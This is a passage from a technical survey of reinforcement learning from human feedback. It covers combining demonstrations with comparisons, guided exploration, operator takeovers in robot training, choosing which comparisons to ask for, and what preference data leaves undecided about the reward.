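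4. The predictor trained on all the comparisons, and the agent trained on the recordings again, now with predicted rewards.
5. The agent played for 50 million steps, while the annotator kept answering questions.

The recordings stayed in the agent's replay buffer throughout training. An additional loss penalized the agent unless its estimated value for the expert's action was at least 1 higher than its estimate for every other action. If the estimate was 3 for the expert's action and 2.5 for an alternative, the alternative was 0.5 above the limit of 2, so the loss was 0.5.

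The researchers repeated the experiments with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons, mostly synthetic. The table shows scores with 6,800 synthetic comparisons plus the automatic ones. The last column gives scores for the same algorithm using the same recordings and the game's own reward.

| Game | Length of the recordings | Expert's average score | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true reward |
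|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 minutes | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 12 minutes | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 37 minutes | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Q\*bert | 84 minutes | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Enduro | 47 minutes | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

Demonstrations greatly improved results in the first four games. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. One demonstrated episode was usually enough to improve results significantly, and half of the recordings worked about as well as all of them. Demonstrations also took little time to record. The recordings for Private Eye take 12 minutes, while 6,800 comparisons take nine hours at 750 an hour. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

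The agent in Montezuma's Revenge still scored less than a tenth of the expert's average. The agent with the true reward did only somewhat better, so most of that shortfall did not come from the comparisons.

Combining comparisons with imitation did not always improve results. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation seriously lowered the score unless the system also used automatic comparisons. In Enduro, the expert played worse than the trained agents, so the demonstrations limited the agents' scores. Gradually removing the imitation loss during training raised the score in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

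In the 20-junction maze, a demonstrator steers the agent to the goal, which shows the correct turn at all 20 junctions. But the demonstrator has to know the way and be able to control the agent. A guide who gives comparisons only has to recognise which of two places is closer to the goal.

### Human Guided Exploration

Torne and colleagues' method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), uses the comparisons only to choose where the agent explores and does not turn them into a reward.

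The agent starts with a goal, which is a particular state, such as a position in a maze or a kitchen with certain doors open. The policy takes the goal as an input, so the same network can head for any state. Training repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a state that the agent has already visited and that seems close to the goal. Torne and colleagues call it a breadcrumb.
2. The agent uses its current policy to go there, and stops when it arrives, runs out of time or gets stuck.
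3. It then takes random actions for a while, which may lead to new states.
4. The system stores the run and trains the policy on the stored runs.
5. From time to time, a person looks at two visited states and says which is closer to the goal. The system uses these answers to choose better breadcrumbs.

The part that chooses breadcrumbs is a network $f(s,g)$ that estimates how far state $s$ is from goal $g$. It learns from the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the person is more likely to pick the state with the smaller $f$. The system then picks each visited state with probability

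$$P(s) = \frac{\exp(-\alpha f(s,g))}{\sum_{s'}\exp(-\alpha f(s',g))}$$

where the sum covers all visited states. If three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4 and $\alpha$ is 1, their probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4%. With $\alpha$ at 3, the first rises to 95%. A large $\alpha$ makes the system trust the guide more, and at $\alpha = 0$ it ignores the guide. As in the maze with unreliable answers, no visited state ever becomes impossible to choose.

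The policy learns without using the person's answers. Suppose the agent sets out for the top room and ends up in a corridor. This was a failed attempt to reach the top room, but it is a correct example of how to reach the corridor. The system therefore treats states the agent reached later in the run as if they had been its goals. For each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it trains the policy to increase

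$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\; g = s_{t+h})$$

where $s_{t+h}$ is the state $h$ steps later. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. A wrong answer from the guide can send the agent to the wrong room, but it can't make the agent learn a false route.

Torne and colleagues conclude that mistakes slow learning but don't harm the final policy. They tested this in a simulated floor with four rooms, where the start is about 1.6 units from the goal. When they added random noise of size 1 to the distances behind the synthetic answers, the estimated distances led toward three places, only one of which was the goal. The agent explored all three and still learned to reach the goal. An agent that treated the estimate as a reward could have settled in either of the wrong places. However, a recorded route may include detours, and a guide who consistently points the wrong way could make the search slower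 than it would be with no guide.

### How HuGE compares with other methods

In the main tests, a program generated the answers for six simulated tasks. The table shows how far the agents were from the goal at the end of training, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own distance scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In the "comparisons as reward" column, a predictor trained on comparisons supplies the reward, as in the 2017 system. The last column uses the exact reward that the program used to generate its answers. The agents in both of these columns were trained with PPO.

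| Task | HuGE | Hindsight relabelling alone | Comparisons as reward | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Opening three kitchen doors in order | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

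HuGE came close to the goal on all six tasks and did about as well as a version that was always given the best intermediate goal. Hindsight relabelling alone failed because the agent practised only the routes it already happened to take.

Only the four rooms and the maze support the argument against optimising a learned reward, because there PPO succeeded with the exact reward and failed with the learned one. On the last four tasks, PPO did about as badly with the exact reward as with the learned one, so the human comparisons can't explain its poor performance.

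An agent can also explore without a guide by seeking out unfamiliar states, as PEBBLE does before its first question, or states on which its reward predictors disagree. Torne and colleagues tried the first approach only in the four rooms, where it got within 0.13 of the goal. They show that in a larger floor plan it searches both sides of the building, although the goal is on one side.

HuGE also needed 40% to 59% fewer human answers in the four rooms than letting a person choose the breadcrumbs directly, because its network could estimate distances for states nobody had judged. The agent still found the goal, though more slowly, when the researchers stopped updating the network after the agent had reached only the second room. Asking people more often reduced the agent's practice time but used more answers in total. The extra answers may be worth collecting on a real robot, where practice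 is slow.

### 109 annotators and two robot tasks

For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 people in 13 countries. These volunteers, acquaintances of the team and its collaborators, watched a video of a successful run and then compared pairs of images on a website. Giving the suggested 30 answers took less than two minutes on average. If nobody answered within 30 seconds, the system skipped that round of questions and continued training.

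The agent learned faster from these answers than from synthetic ones, perhaps because the program's distance formula was crude. It also did better than an agent guided by four annotators. Torne and colleagues take this as a sign that a more varied group does no harm, but the four annotators gave only 1,670 answers, so the first agent may have done better because it had more answers.

They also trained a small robot with an arm on two real tasks, starting each time from five demonstrations. They used the demonstrations to train the policy and to provide comparisons for the distance network, since later moments in a successful run are usually closer to the goal.

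- To learn to pick up and place objects, the robot practised for 20 hours according to the paper's main text, or about 30 according to its appendix. One person gave about 130 answers.
- To learn to draw the letter U, it practised for six hours with 150 answers. Two people rated the drawings from 0 to 10, because nobody had a formula for a good U.

At four seconds each, 130 answers take less than nine minutes. The robot's practice took far longer, even with a guide.

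HuGE must be given the goal at the start. In the drawing task, somebody had to supply a picture of the finished U. The person's answers help the agent reach the goal but don't define it. This makes HuGE unsuitable for teaching a backflip, which is a movement and not a state to reach, or for a task where people work out what they want by comparing clips. HuGE's small number of answers also can't be compared directly with the 900 used to teach Hopper a backflip, because those answers had to convey the goal as well.

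### Correcting the agent's actions

A guide can also change what the agent does while it is acting. Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, let a person press for more or less of an action, for example more force to the right. The task's reward stays the same. For an action with one component, the agent carries out

$$a = a_Q + (0.5\,G + 0.25)\,h, \qquad G = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{policy}}}{\Sigma_{\text{policy}} + \Sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

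Here $a_Q$ is the action the agent would have taken, as a fraction of the available range, and $h$ is 1 or −1 depending on the person's signal. $\Sigma_{\text{policy}}$ measures how much ten versions of the policy disagree, and $\Sigma_{\text{human}}$ is a fixed allowance for imprecise advice. If the versions disagree strongly, a correction shifts the action by up to 75% of the range. If they agree, the correction still shifts the action by 25%, so the person always sees an effect.

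The agent remembers corrected actions and considers them again in similar situations, but uses one only if it expects more reward from it than from its own choice. On three simulated control problems, Scholten and colleagues report much faster learning, and good results even when corrections were wrong.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) distinguishes methods that use human advice by whether the advice is applied to the reward, the estimated value of actions, the choice of an action, or the policy itself. *CueLearner* (2025) is close to Scholten and colleagues' approach. It learns a model of a person's relative feedback and uses it to refine the agent's actions in tasks with sparse rewards. The model can then provide feedback in new situations in place of the person.

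On real robots, the person often takes the controls. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, start with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, and an operator with a three-dimensional joystick steps in when it goes wrong. A separate network detects from camera images when the task is complete and gives a reward of 1. This network defines the goal, and the demonstrations and corrections help the robot learn how to reach it.

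Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, learned tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours, and it succeeded almost every time on most of the tasks. Policies trained by imitation on the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often. Luo and colleagues call human corrections crucial, especially on tasks that are hard to learn from scratch.

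### What newer systems do with a takeover

When an operator rescues a robot and the attempt succeeds, the final reward also raises the estimated value of the mistake that made the rescue necessary. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier systems for causing this by learning from every step of such an attempt in the same way.

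Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat each takeover as a comparison between two actions. The operator's action $a_p$ is better than the action $a_w$ that the robot was about to take. Training moves the policy's current action $\tilde a$ towards the first and away from the second by reducing

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p \rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w \rVert\big)$$

The weight $\beta(s)$ controls how much the operator's choice counts. Its target is $S\big(Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a)\big)$, where $a_p$ is the operator's action, $\tilde a$ is the robot's, $Q$ estimates the future reward of an action, and $S$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model. If the operator's action is worth 0.8 and the robot's 0.3, the target is 0.62, and if the robot's action is better by the same amount, the target is 0.38. A separate loss pushes the weight towards zero in situations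 where the robot acted on its own.

Mo and colleagues report good success rates and fewer interventions than with earlier methods on three real tasks: pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. In the bell task, a robot trained without the operator's preferences tended to move sideways close to the bell, which could tip it over. With the preferences, it learned to press safely from above. The success reward did not require this, so the operator was adding to the goal. A takeover can therefore both help define the goal and guide the robot towards it, even in a system that uses a separate reward.

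*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that also appeared in Enduro, where imitating a mediocre expert held the agent back. The system learns which actions resemble the operator's in a given situation. The robot can choose whichever of these it estimates will work best, with no penalty for departing from what the operator did, but training pulls it back if it goes outside this range. The system also learns how much successful human actions are worth, and penalises estimates that fall below this level.

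Starting from 20 demonstrations per task, ReF-HIL reached 90% success on five real tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. Its final success rates ranged from 91.7% to 100%, higher than those of HIL-SERL and the other methods it was compared with. *Res-HIL* (2026) learns only small corrections to a policy trained by imitation, which it leaves unchanged. It learns these corrections from the operator's actions and uses the timing of the takeovers to shape the reward.

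An AI system may also be able to work out how to do a task without a person demonstrating any actions. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent for this, an AI system that writes and runs programs. By exploring extensively, it mastered tasks that included precise insertion, handling soft objects and long jobs for a mobile robot. It also beat the previous best results in scenes it had not seen before.

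## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

An agent that learns from human judgments has to explore both what its actions do and what the annotator wants. It can find out through practice which torques make Hopper jump, for example, but only the annotator can show it whether a low flip is better than a high jump without a turn.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented in 2016, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that can learn how its environment works without penalty, but incurs a fixed penalty each time it observes its reward. In some situations the agent should study the environment first, so that it knows where information about the reward would be useful. Every game of chess starts from the same board, for example, so learning how good that board is can't help the agent choose a move.

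Choosing comparisons well can't make up for poor exploration of the environment, because the system can only ask about behaviour the agent has produced.

### The expected value of information

The best question is the one whose answer will do most to improve the agent's behaviour. Decision theorists measure this by the expected value of information. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it for a system that recommends products, and the same definition works for an agent choosing a policy:

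$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[J(\pi) \mid r] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[J(\pi)]$$

Here $q$ is a question, $r$ runs over the possible answers, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ by the annotator's standards, which the agent can only estimate. The sum is the reward the agent can expect if it chooses its policy after receiving the answer. The last term is the reward it can expect if it chooses without asking.

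Suppose Hopper can hop fast or hop high, and there is a 60% chance that the annotator wants speed. Choosing the behavior the annotator wants is worth 10, and choosing the other is worth 0. Without asking, the agent should hop fast, which is worth 6 on average. If the annotator's answers are right 90% of the time, following the answer is worth 9 on average, so asking adds 3.

Now suppose the system is already 95% sure that the annotator wants speed. A single answer in favour of height would still leave speed about twice as likely as height, so the agent would hop fast whatever the annotator said, and the question is worth nothing. Two answers in favour of height would make height more likely, and asking twice is worth 0.31. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system that looks only one question ahead will stop asking too early.

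Computing the exact value would take far too long. For each possible answer, the system would have to update its beliefs and then find the best policy, which took about a day of training in the 2017 Atari experiments. Those experiments considered about ten candidate pairs for each of 5,500 comparisons. Evaluating two possible answers for every candidate would take 110,000 training runs, or about 300 years on one machine, and would still look only one question ahead. Looking further ahead is infeasible even in very simple problems. For an agent that repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions, each of which either gives a reward or doesn't, Krueger and colleagues estimate that there are roughly $n^{2K}$ belief states to consider over $n$ rounds. With 6 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is $10^{48}$.

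Researchers have therefore used substitutes that are easier to compute. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues started from a simpler quantity, the expected value of the better of the new run and the best run so far, and had to approximate even that. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) counts only the expected change in the value of the agent's current situation, and assumes the agent's value estimates are already optimal.

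Another substitute is to ask the question that most reduces uncertainty about the reward. This is easier to compute, but Vendrov and colleagues object that often only a small part of the information matters for the decision. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn, and has time for only four moves. The two routes that might be best both pick up the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A system that tried to learn the whole reward would ask about all four.

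Lindner and colleagues sample several reward functions that fit the answers so far and train a policy for each. They then find the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and ask the question whose answer should most reduce that uncertainty. Their method needed significantly fewer questions than earlier methods in their simulations, but it has to keep training extra policies to choose its questions.

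### Where three predictors disagree

Christiano and colleagues wrote that comparisons should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, but they used a much simpler method. Their system draws about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs. Each of the three predictors in its ensemble estimates the probability that the annotator will prefer the left clip, and the system shows the annotator the pairs for which these estimates have the highest variance.

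The table works through four invented pairs from the backflip task.

| Left clip / right clip | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean flip / fall | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.0001 |
| Crouch / similar crouch | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Half turn / small hop | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
| High jump without a turn / low flip | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.127 |

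The system would ask about the last pair, the half turn and the hop. Predictors 1 and 2 have learned to reward height and predictor 3 has learned to reward turning, so at least one of them has to change whichever clip the annotator chooses. The average prediction for the two crouches is just as close to 0.5, so a rule that picked pairs by that average could not distinguish the two cases. But each predictor gives the crouches roughly even odds, so an answer about them would mostly reflect chance.

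Choosing pairs by variance still does not account for whether an answer would change the agent's behaviour. In the food example, if the predictors disagreed about the cherry, the system would ask about it, even though the robot will collect it anyway. The rule also does not account for whether the annotator can tell which clip is better. Because it scores each pair separately, it can fill a batch with near-copies of the same question.

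Christiano and colleagues compared the rule with random choice, using 700 synthetic labels on each robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game. They called the rule a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) interpreted the same results as an improvement on about three quarters of the tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no gain in their follow-up Atari study.

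Gleave and Irving also tested the variance rule on language, using a 417-million-parameter predictor that judged summaries of Reddit posts. They trained it on real human comparisons that other researchers had already collected. The system repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the answer to the most promising one, until it had 4,096 answers. Neither the variance rule nor two alternatives did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

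A further test suggests why. Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human answers and treated its predictions as the truth, which let them measure each predictor's error exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. They suspect the ensemble's members were too similar, because all started from the same pre-trained language model and at first differed only in a random final layer. They also note that their test may have understated the benefit of selection, since the system could only choose from existing pairs, not create better ones.

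### RUNE

Uncertainty can also steer the agent itself, so that it produces clips worth asking about. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, do this by paying the agent for behaviour on which the predictors disagree. Their method, RUNE, gives each step the reward

$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

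where the first term is the average of the predictors' rewards and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ is their standard deviation. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05. If three predictors give a step rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.22, so the agent receives 0.411. It would therefore choose this step over one to which all three gave 0.405. With $\rho$ at 0.0001, one of the values Liang and colleagues tried, the weight halves about every 6,900 steps. The disagreement itself also shrinks as answers come in.

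RUNE explores throughout training, while PEBBLE searches for unfamiliar postures only at the start. RUNE also does not seek out an unfamiliar posture if the predictors agree about it. The table shows final success rates on six simulated robot-arm tasks when Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE and used a program to answer the comparisons.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
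| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Average | | 82% | 95% |

PEBBLE alone averaged 90% with twice as many labels, so on these tasks adding RUNE helped more than doubling the number of labels. PEBBLE chose its comparisons by disagreement both with and without RUNE, so the gain came from changing the agent's behaviour. But each figure averages only five runs, and the results varied a lot. For closing a door, the average was 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

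Bonuses for reaching unfamiliar or unpredictable states also helped PEBBLE, though less than RUNE did. On the door-opening task, Liang and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true one and found that RUNE brought the two closer together, and did so sooner. This supports their explanation that the agent was producing more informative clips. Ensembles of three, five and seven predictors worked about equally well.

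### UBP2

RUNE's agent discovers an uncertain step by taking it. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, let the agent look for uncertain steps in imagination. Their system learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before moving. It scores an imagined run of $H$ steps as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

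Each $\mu$ is an ensemble's average prediction and each $\sigma$ its uncertainty. The superscript $r$ marks the reward, $d$ the dynamics (how the environment responds to actions), and $q$ the value of everything that happens after the imagined run ends. The $\sigma^r$ term encourages the agent to explore what the annotator wants, and the $\sigma^d$ term encourages it to explore the environment. The system adjusts the three weights $\lambda$ automatically. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Once it has used up its comparisons, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

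UBP2 also changes the choice of pairs to compare. It favours clips with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty, and it ranks pairs from all the stored experience. This is closer to choosing pairs by their value of information, because a question about promising behaviour is more likely to affect what the agent does next.

On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, UBP2 averaged 76.1% success, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. These figures average success over the whole of training, so they reward early learning and come out lower than the final rates in the previous table. RUNE is also not the fairest comparison, because it doesn't plan. The same planner without any use of uncertainty reached 62.6%, so uncertainty was worth 13.5 points. Nabail and colleagues also removed one component at a time:

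| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about later value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about dynamics | 69.8% |
| Ordinary choice of comparisons | 69.3% |
| None of the four | 62.6% |

The bonus that resembles RUNE's hardly mattered, while exploring the environment and choosing comparisons well made much larger differences. Choosing comparisons also uses uncertainty about the reward, so that uncertainty was still useful, but more for deciding what to ask than how to move. The order of the smaller effects could easily change with more runs, since the standard errors on individual tasks often exceeded 10 points. A simulated annotator gave all the answers.

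### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest reported gain comes from language models, where the agent writes a response to a prompt and the annotator chooses between two responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared four ways of collecting and using these choices. The experiments used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model that had already learned from example responses but not from comparisons, and 200,000 training prompts on subjects including writing, coding, mathematics and science.

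| Method | Source of the responses | Training | Pair shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | The predictor first, then the language model, after all choices are in | Random |
| Periodic | The latest model | Both start afresh after every 25,600 choices, using all the data so far | Random |
| Online | The current model | Both change a little after every 64 choices | Random two of 16 responses |
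| Information-directed exploration | The current model | As online, plus an ensemble | The two of 16 responses with the most disagreement |

In all four methods, the language model learns from the predictor's estimate $p$ that one response would beat another. The signal is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which makes likely winners more probable and likely losers less so. Online training with this signal improved the model for a while and then ruined it. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive constant to every signal, which they call an affirmative nudge. Both online methods use the nudge.

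The ensemble has 100 members, but they share the predictor's large network and add well under 5% to its parameters. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks that sit on top of the shared one. One is trained on the choices, and the other keeps its random starting weights. Training can make the first network cancel out the second on responses like those already judged, but nothing makes it do so elsewhere, so the members' predictions still differ on unfamiliar responses.

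For each prompt $X$, the model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The system picks

$$\arg\max_{Y,Y'}\; \text{Var}_Z\big[\,p(Y \succ Y' \mid X, Z)\,\big]$$

where $Z$ runs over the 100 members. This is the 2017 rule with a bigger ensemble. The ensemble only chooses the questions, and the language model trains on a separate single estimate of the reward. In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about water in vegetables is positive or negative. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

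Asghari and colleagues measured how often each trained model's response beat the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration did as well with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as the offline method did with 200,000. Gleave and Irving allow five minutes for a person to compare two summaries. At that rate, 200,000 comparisons would take one person eight years of full-time work, and 20,000 would take under ten months.

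The paper's abstract also gives a gain of 1,000 times, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to the win rates, where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The extended curves imply that a million choices with the new method would match a billion with the offline one. A billion is 5,000 times as many choices as their experiments used, and a small error in $b$ would greatly change the result.

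A simulator answered all of these questions in place of people. It was a larger predictor, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. For each pair, it calculated a Bradley-Terry probability and chose an answer at random according to that probability. The same simulator judged the final win rates. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a model can learn the simulator's preferences, which are much more complicated than a game score. Real annotators are less consistent than the simulator, which could reduce the gain.

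### Why selection might work here and not on Atari

The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. On Atari, Ibarz and colleagues tested selection against random choice. The tenfold gain reported by Asghari and colleagues is for a method that combines selection with online training and the nudge, measured against a method with neither of those additions. The fair test of selection is information-directed exploration against the online method, which asked about random pairs. Asghari and colleagues show a clear advantage there too, but they don't report how many fewer choices it required.

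Any explanation of the remaining difference is conjecture. The ensembles may differ in quality, since three predictors give a very rough estimate of variance and a hundred give a much better one. Similarity between members, which Gleave and Irving blamed, can't be the whole problem, because Asghari and colleagues' members share nearly all their parameters. The fixed random networks may supply the variety that Gleave and Irving's ensemble lacked. The simplest check would be to repeat the Gemma experiment with three members, which Asghari and colleagues don't report doing.

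Random choice may also be harder to beat on Atari. Two random clips from a game usually show different events, and a few thousand clips cover much of what can happen. Sixteen responses to one prompt may include many paraphrases, so a random pair is more likely to provide little new information. The ensemble also slowed the predictor's updates on Atari, whereas small additions to a network that has already processed the response require little extra computation.

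Other results for language models are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that active selection makes data collection more efficient, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no improvement in win rates over random choice. The second study trained models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on the comparisons, without a separate predictor. Active selection also made each round of choosing and training take about 20 times as long. In some runs, training on random pairs badly damaged the general abilities of one small model, Gemma-2B, and active selection prevented this.

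This result is weaker evidence against the DeepMind method than it seems, because Oh and colleagues tested a very different rule. They chose the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. A large difference means that the model already predicts which response will win. If the estimates differ by 5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the response with the higher estimate a 99.3% chance of winning, and an answer carries only about 0.06 bits of information if that probability is right. The 2017 rule would not select such a pair unless the predictors disagreed about which response would win.

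## What the judgments leave undecided about the goal

Choosing better questions reduces the number of answers a system needs, but no number of answers would settle everything about the goal. Nabail and colleagues note that comparisons can only narrow the reward down to a group of functions that predict the same answers. This is harmless if agents trained on any of those functions would behave alike, but sometimes they would not.

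The simplest case is a constant added to the reward for every step, which changes no comparison between clips of equal length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that the constant can still reverse the goal of a task when attempts vary in length. Suppose a delivery van receives −1 for each step on plain road and −2 for each step on brick, and an attempt ends when the van reaches its destination or after 100 steps. Adding 3 to every step gives a second reward, with 2 for each step on plain road and 1 for each step on brick.

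| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step clip on plain road | −2 | 4 |
| Two-step clip on brick | −4 | 2 |
| Predicted chance that the annotator prefers plain road | 88% | 88% |
| Whole attempt: five steps on plain road to the destination | −5 | 10 |
| Whole attempt: 100 steps on plain road without arriving | −100 | 200 |

The two rewards predict identical answers, but an agent trained on the first drives to the destination and an agent trained on the second avoids it. In experiments with such tasks, Knox and colleagues found that predictors based on summed reward failed catastrophically without a correction, on both human and synthetic answers. The 2017 system avoids this problem by hiding where episodes end. Comparing clips of different lengths would also help, because adding 3 to the reward at each step raises a four-step clip's total by 12 but a two-step clip's by only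 6.

### Which ambiguities change the agent's behaviour

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an unlimited supply of various kinds of data would still leave undecided about the reward. They count an ambiguity as harmless for training an agent if every reward that fits the data has the same best policies. For comparisons, the ambiguity depends on what people compare and on the mistakes they make.

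| What people compare | What stays open | Can it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for steps that cannot happen | No |
| Complete runs, with Bradley-Terry errors | Some kinds of reward shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach | No |
| Clips of any length, without errors | Sometimes, how much better one clip is than another | Yes, if outcomes depend on chance |

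The first row doesn't apply to the van, whose clips all had the same length. The shaping in the second row rewards changes in progress and adds the same total to every complete run, so comparing complete runs can't reveal it. It doesn't affect which policy is best, though it can affect how easily an agent finds that policy.

Surprisingly, the third row means that an annotator who never makes a mistake provides less information than one who sometimes does. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator who prefers one clip to another 88% of the time values it 2 points more, and one who prefers it 73% of the time values it 1 point more. An annotator who always picks the better clip reveals the order of the two clips but not the size of the difference.

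An example from Knox and colleagues shows why the order may not be enough. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss, where the loss is worth −10. An error-free annotator prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether a win is worth 11 or 9. But the gamble is worth 0.5 on average if a win is worth 11 and −0.5 if it is worth 9, so the agent should gamble only in the first case. Skalse and colleagues stress that recovering the sizes of the rewards relies heavily on people's errors following the assumed formula exactly.

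These results also depend on the agent acting in the environment where it was trained. Suppose an action leaves a floor wet or dry with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for dry and 0 for wet, so an expert would behave identically under both, and demonstrations can't distinguish them. If the floor then ends up wet nine times out of ten, the averages become 1 and 0.2. Comparisons can distinguish the two rewards, because a person can compare a clip that ends with a wet floor with one that ends with a dry floor. But they provide no information about steps that never occur in training. If a door is always locked in the simulator, the learned reward for walking through it depends only on how the network generalises.

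### Do people add up the reward?

So far the annotator's choice has depended on the reward summed over the clip. Suppose a car receives −1 per step until it reaches its goal. In one clip, it starts 10 steps from the goal and drives 3 steps towards it. In the other, it starts 2 steps from the goal and drives 3 steps away from it. Both clips sum to −3, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, although many people would prefer the first.

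Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. In an environment without chance, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that runs from situation $s_0$ to situation $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from $s$ onwards. The first car could have expected −10 at the start. It collected −3 and can still expect −7, so its regret is 0. The second could have expected −2, collected −3 and now expects −5, so its regret is 6. Putting regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of summed reward, with the sign reversed, gives the first car a 99.8% chance.

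Unlike summed reward, regret changes when adding a constant to the reward makes a different action best, as it did for the van. Knox and colleagues proved that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward whose best policies are the right ones, even if nobody makes errors in comparing.

The researchers tested the idea with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and the roads had small costs and coins. Participants learned the rules and each event's dollar value, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

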